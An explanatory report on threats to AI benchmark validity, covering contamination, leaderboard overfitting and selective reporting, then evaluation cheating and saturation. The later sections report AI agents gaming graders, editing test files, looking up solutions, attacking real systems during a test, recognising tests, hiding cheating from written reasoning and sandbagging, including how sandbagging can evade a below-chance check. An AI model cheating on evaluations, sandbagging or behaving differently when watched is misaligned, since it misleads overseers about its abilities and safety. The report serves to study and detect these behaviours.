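Instead of working out what a model has memorised, evaluators can write a new benchmark that closely matches the old one. If the model does much worse on the new items, its old score was probably inflated. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, GSM1k, which closely matches GSM8K.

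Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models, with the same mix of solution lengths as GSM8K. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further review, the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since big numbers are harder for models.

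Several checks suggested that the two sets were equally difficult. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin test, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the twin test but still solved more than half of its problems.

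A twin can show that a score is inflated, but not why. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops in score on the twin, which suggests memorisation, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and showed minimal inflation. One Mistral model had a large drop although it did not assign the wording an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training indirectly gave it information about the solutions.

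Small differences between a benchmark and its twin are also hard to interpret. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% on both sets could easily show a gap of up to about 3 points by chance. A twin loses its value once developers have trained on it, so the team kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it by June 2025.

### Close imitations of a test

A twin can miss score inflation caused by training on imitations of a benchmark, because a model trained on them may score just as well on the twin's new items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that have the same content as a test item but different wording. They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training for such examples, then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on both natural and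 artificial ones.

Training on imitations of some of a benchmark's items also raised scores on its other items, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, imitations could raise scores on those other items at least as much as exact copies did. Training on examples that were only about similar topics had no such effect. The models had apparently become better at that benchmark's kind of question without improving more broadly.

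Evaluators can therefore look for this problem by comparing scores on different benchmarks of the same ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies a version of this check to leading models, looking for scores that become inflated after a benchmark's release. However, two benchmarks never measure exactly the same ability, so a higher score on one may reflect a real strength.

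The recent studies show that contamination can raise scores and that the usual checks often miss it, but they don't show how much it inflates the scores of today's strongest commercial models. The largest model LeakScale tested was Gemma 4 31B, and the six models Reddy tested date from 2024 and 2025. GSM1k's reassuring result for leading models is from 2024 and covers only simple arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about harder benchmarks now.

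### Repeated tuning against one test

A team can overfit to a test without training on it. If the team tries a hundred changes to a model and keeps those that raise the model's score on one benchmark, some of the changes it keeps will have helped only on that benchmark's items.

An extreme example shows how much leaderboard scores can reveal about a test's secret answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser reports the exact score of every submission. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers. About half score below 50%, and the participant reverses every answer in those. The 100 sets are now right on about 51.8% of the questions on average. If the participant then submits the majority answer to each question, the score will be about 64%, but on new questions it would still be about 50%.

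*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. It rounds each score it shows to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the step is 2 points and the best score so far is 80%. If the next submission scores 81.5%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If it scores 82.6%, the leaderboard shows 82%. The team never finds out about small gains, so it cannot build on those that are due to luck.

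With a step of 2 points, a team's displayed score can rise only about 50 times, however many submissions it makes. This limits how much the team can learn about the answers. The proof counts every sequence of submissions that the feedback could lead to, and shows that a seriously misleading score is unlikely in any of them. For *k* submissions and *n* items, the largest error grows no faster than

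(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would multiply that error by 10, but the Ladder's error limit by only about 1.26. The Ladder's guarantee weakens if a team uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

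Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's because the participants had done little overfitting. Reusing a test makes overfitting possible but does not always cause much of it.

The Ladder works only if an organiser controls every run, but language model developers can run a public benchmark as often as they like without telling anyone. Kaggle's other safeguard, which is easier to copy, is to calculate the final ranking on a separate part of the test that gives no feedback during the contest. A large drop in score on that part is a sign of overfitting, but the part has to stay unused until the end.

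### Reporting the best of many variants

Developers can also inflate a score by choosing which result to publish. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 500 items. The standard error of each score is 1.79 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

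1.54 × 1.79 ≈ 2.8 points.

The developer can therefore expect to report about 82.8%, although no variant has a true score above 80%. A competitor with an equally good model but only one attempt would appear almost 3 points behind. By the same calculation, the expected gain is 1.0 point with two variants, 3.6 with 27 and 4.5 with 100.

The errors are usually correlated, because the variants answer the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the expected gain from ten variants falls to about 1.9 points. If some variants really are better, part of the gain is real, since the developer is more likely to pick one of those.

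When a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be inflated by luck. Readers cannot detect this bias from the published score, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for it, so they need to know how many variants the developer tested. An evaluator can remove the bias by testing the chosen variant again on new items, because luck on the original items does not carry over.

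### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The main dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers privately tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 such variants on the main leaderboard and Meta had 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

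To measure the advantage of testing several variants, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but the paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

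LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that new votes then shrink the gain towards zero. On this scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins just under 52% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. LMArena also said that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than normal statistical error, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

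Choosing the higher-scoring of the identical copies inflates the score even though, as LMArena correctly says, the copies differed only by chance. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because those votes measure the chosen variant again and played no part in choosing it. But they do not show how many variants a developer discarded. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to enter many models and hide the weaker results.

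Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants. Developers can still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately under the policy LMArena updated in September (LMArena, 2025). If they release one, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

The study also found that developers had unequal access to the Arena's data, which can help them train models to score well there. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result may not apply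 to the live leaderboard. The result is still good evidence that training for one kind of test can raise a model's scores on it without improving the model generally.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena, but users had voted on a different model from the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

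The released version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post that Tech Edition quotes in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. The experimental model's score may have been accurate, but it was misleading about the model people could download. A simple safeguard is to test the released model and publish its exact version with the score.

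### Private test sets

Keeping test items secret makes it much harder for developers to train on them or imitate them. But it does not prevent selective reporting, and a developer that receives a score after every attempt can still tune its model to the test. Private test sets also don't seem to saturate more slowly than public ones (see the section after next).

Outsiders also cannot check a secret benchmark for wrong reference answers or unfair graders, so they have to trust the organisation that runs it. Expert review before release is not enough, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators such as Scale AI, which created GSM1k. Scale AI also sells training data to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in how their models perform.

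Testing a commercial model usually means sending the test items to its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them. Zhang and colleagues thought such misuse was unlikely, but held back some extra GSM1k problems in case it happened. The developer can instead give the evaluator the model, but then the developer has to trust the evaluator to protect it.

NIST is trying to act as a neutral third party. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, tests models on data their developers cannot access. Under NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations can contribute an unpublished dataset with a task, and developers can volunteer models for testing. NIST treats the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of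 uncertainty.

AITE is still very small. It started with results from a single model and three tests, on images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, but its *FAQs* warn that current results should not be expected to carry over to new data or tasks. The road map sets no limit on how many variants a developer can submit, so developers could still select among variants even if the programme protects its data well.

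Organisers of private tests can reduce the need for trust by publishing some sample items, letting independent experts inspect the rest, and committing to a release date, as GSM1k's creators did. They can also record every submission and publish each developer's total number of submissions alongside its best score.

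## Models that cheat on a test or recognise it

A model can get the answers during a test even if the benchmark was kept out of its training data. An agent with a command line can download a published solution or disable a check that its program would fail. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with real users. Either behaviour can make the score misleading, even if the test item is sound.

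### Looking up answers and gaming the grader

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports findings from old test runs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests models. It defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

They distinguish two ways of doing this. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information during the test that gives away the solution, such as a walkthrough on a website. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even on a benchmark newer than the model. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended task.

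Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that the evaluator's intention is what matters for measurement. If a task should measure whether an agent can break into a server, an agent that finds the answer online has not shown that it can, even if nobody told it to stay offline. Such shortcuts also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that doesn't.

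CAISI had language models search the transcripts for cheating, and people then confirmed every successful case. The table combines CAISI's counts with Hamin and Edelman's percentages. In Cybench's hacking challenges, the agent must find a secret piece of text called a flag. CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack servers through a known software vulnerability.

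| Benchmark | How agents passed | Models | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 items) | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 items) | Removed checks from the code or wrote code that only suited the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
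| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Overloaded the server instead of using the intended vulnerability | At least five models | 4.8% |

Successful cheating was rare, but attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI tested for this on Cybench guessed at a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but no guess was right. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited test files, which did not help them because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

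The success rates therefore depend on the benchmark as well as on the models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, and repairing those tasks would remove most of the 4.8%. The rates are also lower limits, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. The effect can be much larger where an agent can easily find the answers. CAISI cites a study by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluators blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

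### Attempts by newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, counted attempts to cheat instead of successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defined cheating as an action that takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope. An LLM monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run of AISI's cybersecurity tests, which also ask agents to find flags. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found.

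All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not.

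These rates are far higher than CAISI's, but they include every detected attempt to cheat, while CAISI's include only runs that passed because of cheating. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, none of the published results includes a successful cheat. The two reviews cover different models, tasks and rules, so comparing them does not show whether cheating became more common between 2025 and 2026.

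It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI warned in its *Conclusion* (2025) that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models get better at finding new ways to do it. In an earlier experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes slightly more often when they reasoned for longer. AISI, however, found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and thinks how developers train a model matters more. Even if more capable models don't try to cheat more often, they may succeed more often. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models in the sample,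 solved Cybench tasks by searching online.

AISI also tested whether evaluators could catch cheating by asking the model about it. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some said a prohibited action was allowed, but they may have misunderstood the rules.

A model's written reasoning was not reliable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Written reasoning can therefore help confirm that a model cheated but cannot rule it out, so a monitor has to examine the actions themselves.

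### How to score a run with cheating

Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to count it, and this decision can matter more than anything else about the test. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

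In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
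| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these results a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long time horizon. The highest estimate is far outside the range the tasks can measure.

A simpler example shows why the rules give such different scores. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and passes the other 20 by cheating. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without the loopholes, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 tasks, so its honest score lies between 50% and 70%. Discarding the 20 tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Using that as the honest score assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded tasks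 as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats on tasks too hard for it.

METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

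An outdated version of the test environment allowed the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 to copy some of its answers on SWE-bench Verified. Its developer then ran the model in the official environment and lowered the claimed score from 81.4% to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

Wang and colleagues estimate that copied answers accounted for about 20 points of the model's score. Counting them all as failures would have lowered the score to about 61%, but the corrected score is only 5 points below the original claim. If the model's other results stayed about the same, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied items without copying. This is only a rough estimate because the corrected score is the developer's own. Still, it shows that a strict penalty can greatly understate a model's ability, and that rerunning the test without the loophole measures that ability better than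 any scoring rule.

### Tests that reached real systems

An agent searching for shortcuts can also act outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while being tested. The Decoder describes the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

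AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The mistake does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not determine how far the agent had treated the real targets as part of a fictional exercise. The incident is strong evidence that evaluators cannot rely on an agent to stay within a test, but for these reasons it is a poor guide to how often such models would attack people in ordinary use.

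### Recognising a test

Recognising a test is a bigger problem when the test measures behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, than when it measures mathematical ability. It can make a model behave better than usual, or worse if the model plays along with an obviously fictional scenario because nothing real is at stake. Recognising a mathematics test does not give a model the answers, although a model that identifies the benchmark may search for them.

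Evaluators can count how often a model mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are lower limits because they exclude cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

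Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. This probably gives an upper limit on how often the model recognises tests unprompted, since a model may be able to tell the difference when asked but never consider the question otherwise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 12 models, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

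The study measured recognition by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These figures depend on which questions researchers ask and which real conversations they use. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most realistic. The identity of the model in the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing questions separately for each model and using real conversations from the same model family.

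Standard tests can be very easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The main clues were plain, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

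Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of recognition there. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on each of six open models. At its best layer, every probe could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts expressed no awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and expressed awareness stayed below 0.19. Models expressed awareness so rarely that the correlation could only be so high, but the result still suggests that a model's silence is weak evidence about whether it has recognised a test.

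Researchers can check such methods against a known answer by using a model trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a function expects) to its Python code only during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how they look for responses that contain the hints but do not mention a test. Such a response shows that the trained model recognised the test without saying so, but an ordinary model gives no such signal.

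### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In some experiments, researchers changed models' internal activity to make them treat a situation more or less like a test. This changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave.

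Other researchers added or removed statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but another, on open reasoning models, found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good safety result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

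This doubt alone can make a test useless. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model had so often mentioned being tested.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, because a low score makes the model look safe. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), developers can cause sandbagging by accident, because a superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may teach a model to hide it instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag on these tests.

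One test for sandbagging comes from neuropsychology, where examiners use it to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score about as well as by guessing, so a much lower score means they know the answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and gives 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

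A model can easily defeat this test by always picking the first option. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, it will score about 25%, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers, so a score near chance does not rule out sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found this kind of behaviour in small models told to underperform, which favoured certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the correct answer.

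Other methods try to recover the hidden ability. Researchers can train the model further on the task or add random noise to its internal values. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that some of its ability was hidden. To test these methods, researchers train "password-locked" models, which do well only if the prompt contains a certain password, and then try to get the good performance without it. Success is only indirect evidence that a method works on other models, since a model that learned to underperform in another way may be harder to unlock. Researchers can also use linear probes to look for internal signs of deception, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that the probes' accuracy varies between models and that they generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

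### Would realistic tests solve the problem?

If a model could not tell a test from real use, it could not behave differently in the test. Many researchers are therefore trying to make tests more realistic, but the best methods so far are still well short of making them indistinguishable from real use.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri's simulated conversations more realistic. At each step, the auditor drafted several messages, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the auditor revised them. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

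To measure the effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. The revisions raised how often the models chose the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. All four models could still usually recognise the audit when asked. Dish, which runs the tested model inside a real coding product, raised the rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to only 2% or 3% for the other four models in that experiment.

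However, the more realistic audits kept less closely to the purpose of the scenario, especially those of GPT-5.5, whose average score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also behaved differently. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests, because these now came up gradually during routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. In the original audits, it had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor presented proof of wrongdoing and left it with nobody to consult. The realistic audits did not create that situation.

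A change in the rate of misbehaviour after such revisions can therefore mean that the model no longer recognises the test, or that the test now measures something else. Unrealistic tests can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. In a study of Gemini agents that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

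Some clues that a model is being tested will remain however realistic the simulation is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates test awareness caused by the environment, such as a badly imitated tool, from test awareness caused by the task. The second kind may be unavoidable, because developers rarely give models high-stakes tasks in real use. A sudden opportunity to sabotage a competitor is good reason to suspect a test, even if every file and tool looks real.

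Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from real conversations. They take a conversation that a user had with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model answer that message. The rates at which GPT-5.2 labelled simulated and real conversations as tests differed by at most a factor of 2.6. For coding agents, the team added a second model that imitates the tools and has access to the original session and the project's code. When another model compared a real ending with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance.

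The method also predicted real behaviour reasonably well. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted.

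However, a sample of ordinary conversations gives a model few opportunities for rare and serious misbehaviour. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Realistic simulation can replace many tests of everyday behaviour, but evaluators still need artificial scenarios for the most dangerous behaviour, and models are likely to recognise those scenarios as tests.

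### What evaluators can do

The easiest defence is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Evaluators can isolate the grader and the reference answers, and they can limit internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, as Epoch AI does, while its cybersecurity tests let agents install software but visit only approved websites. These limits make some tasks less realistic, since programmers can normally search the internet, so evaluators have to weigh that loss against the benefit for each benchmark.

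Since its incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved within the rules. These checks improve the measurement too, because an impossible task encourages models to cheat, and a model that follows the rules can't pass it.

The instructions should state every rule the evaluator will enforce. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench told agents not to look up further details of the vulnerability, but didn't say they had to use it. The new prompt says that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. It also explicitly allows agents to download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher would. With clearer rules, the transcript reviewers could more easily judge what was cheating, and raised fewer false alarms.

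Evaluators need to read transcripts, using software to choose which ones. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each transcript. Each model receives a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, as well as the grader's verdict and the intended solution. It rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for suspected cheating, and the system flags the transcript if the average rating is at least 5.

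People should confirm what such a system flags, because most alarms can be false when cheating is rare. Suppose that agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, and that the system catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 90 real cases and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. A person would then have to read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000. Evaluators can build such a system with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

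Reviewing transcripts can also reveal faults that lower scores. In a study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that one model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology as its answer. The grader counted these refusals as ordinary failures, so the score was a poor measure of whether the model could do the tasks.

Evaluators should report cheating separately from the main score. They should state how many runs contained an attempt, how many passed because of it, and what the score would be with those runs counted as failures and with them counted as successes. If the two scores are close, cheating made little difference. If they are as far apart as METR's 11 and 270 hours, the evaluator should close the loopholes and run the test again before making any claim about the model's ability. For tests of behaviour, the report should also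 include how often the model mentioned being tested and how well it could recognise the test when asked.

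## Judging whether a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score near its ceiling and it no longer reliably separates them. If the five best models all score between 95% and 97%, for example, they may be equally good at the task, or the benchmark may be unable to measure the differences between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a numerical measure of saturation and calculates it for 60 benchmarks.

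### Saturation, stagnation and human-level performance

The best models can also tie well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. Their example is LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination. The five best models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%. Such a tie can come from too few items, faulty items, or a weakness that all current models share.

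Stagnation can end when developers find a better way to build models. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. Better methods can't restart progress on a saturated benchmark, because there is almost nothing left to gain.

To distinguish saturation from stagnation, evaluators need to know the highest achievable score, which faulty items can put well below 100%. A tie at 79% is saturation if a fifth of the items reject correct answers, because the maximum is then about 80%, but it is stagnation if all the items are sound.

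Saturation is separate from human-level performance. If specialists average 70% on a test and the best models score between 75% and 90%, the models have passed the human level, but their scores are still far enough apart to rank them clearly. Models can also tie below the human level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because many benchmarks have none and on others they were measured inconsistently.

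Some researchers use a simple threshold instead. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants, and counted a benchmark as saturated if more than half of the models scored above 80%. SNIPS counted as saturated because 32 models did. This rule measures how high the scores are, not how far apart they are. LiveBench's leaders were almost impossible to rank, though they scored just below the threshold. A 1,000-item benchmark on which five models scored 82%, 86%, 90%, 94% and 98% would count as saturated, even though those models are easy to rank.

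Developers also stop reporting scores on old benchmarks. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. The paper warns that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make its model look better. Missing scores also make saturation harder to measure, because the public leaderboard then contains only older models.

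### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is a valid test of a task and the best models all reach its ceiling, they can do the task. Evaluators can then measure that task less closely and test something harder. Saturation is a problem only when the models still differ in ways that matter and the benchmark is too small, too easy or too narrow to detect the differences.

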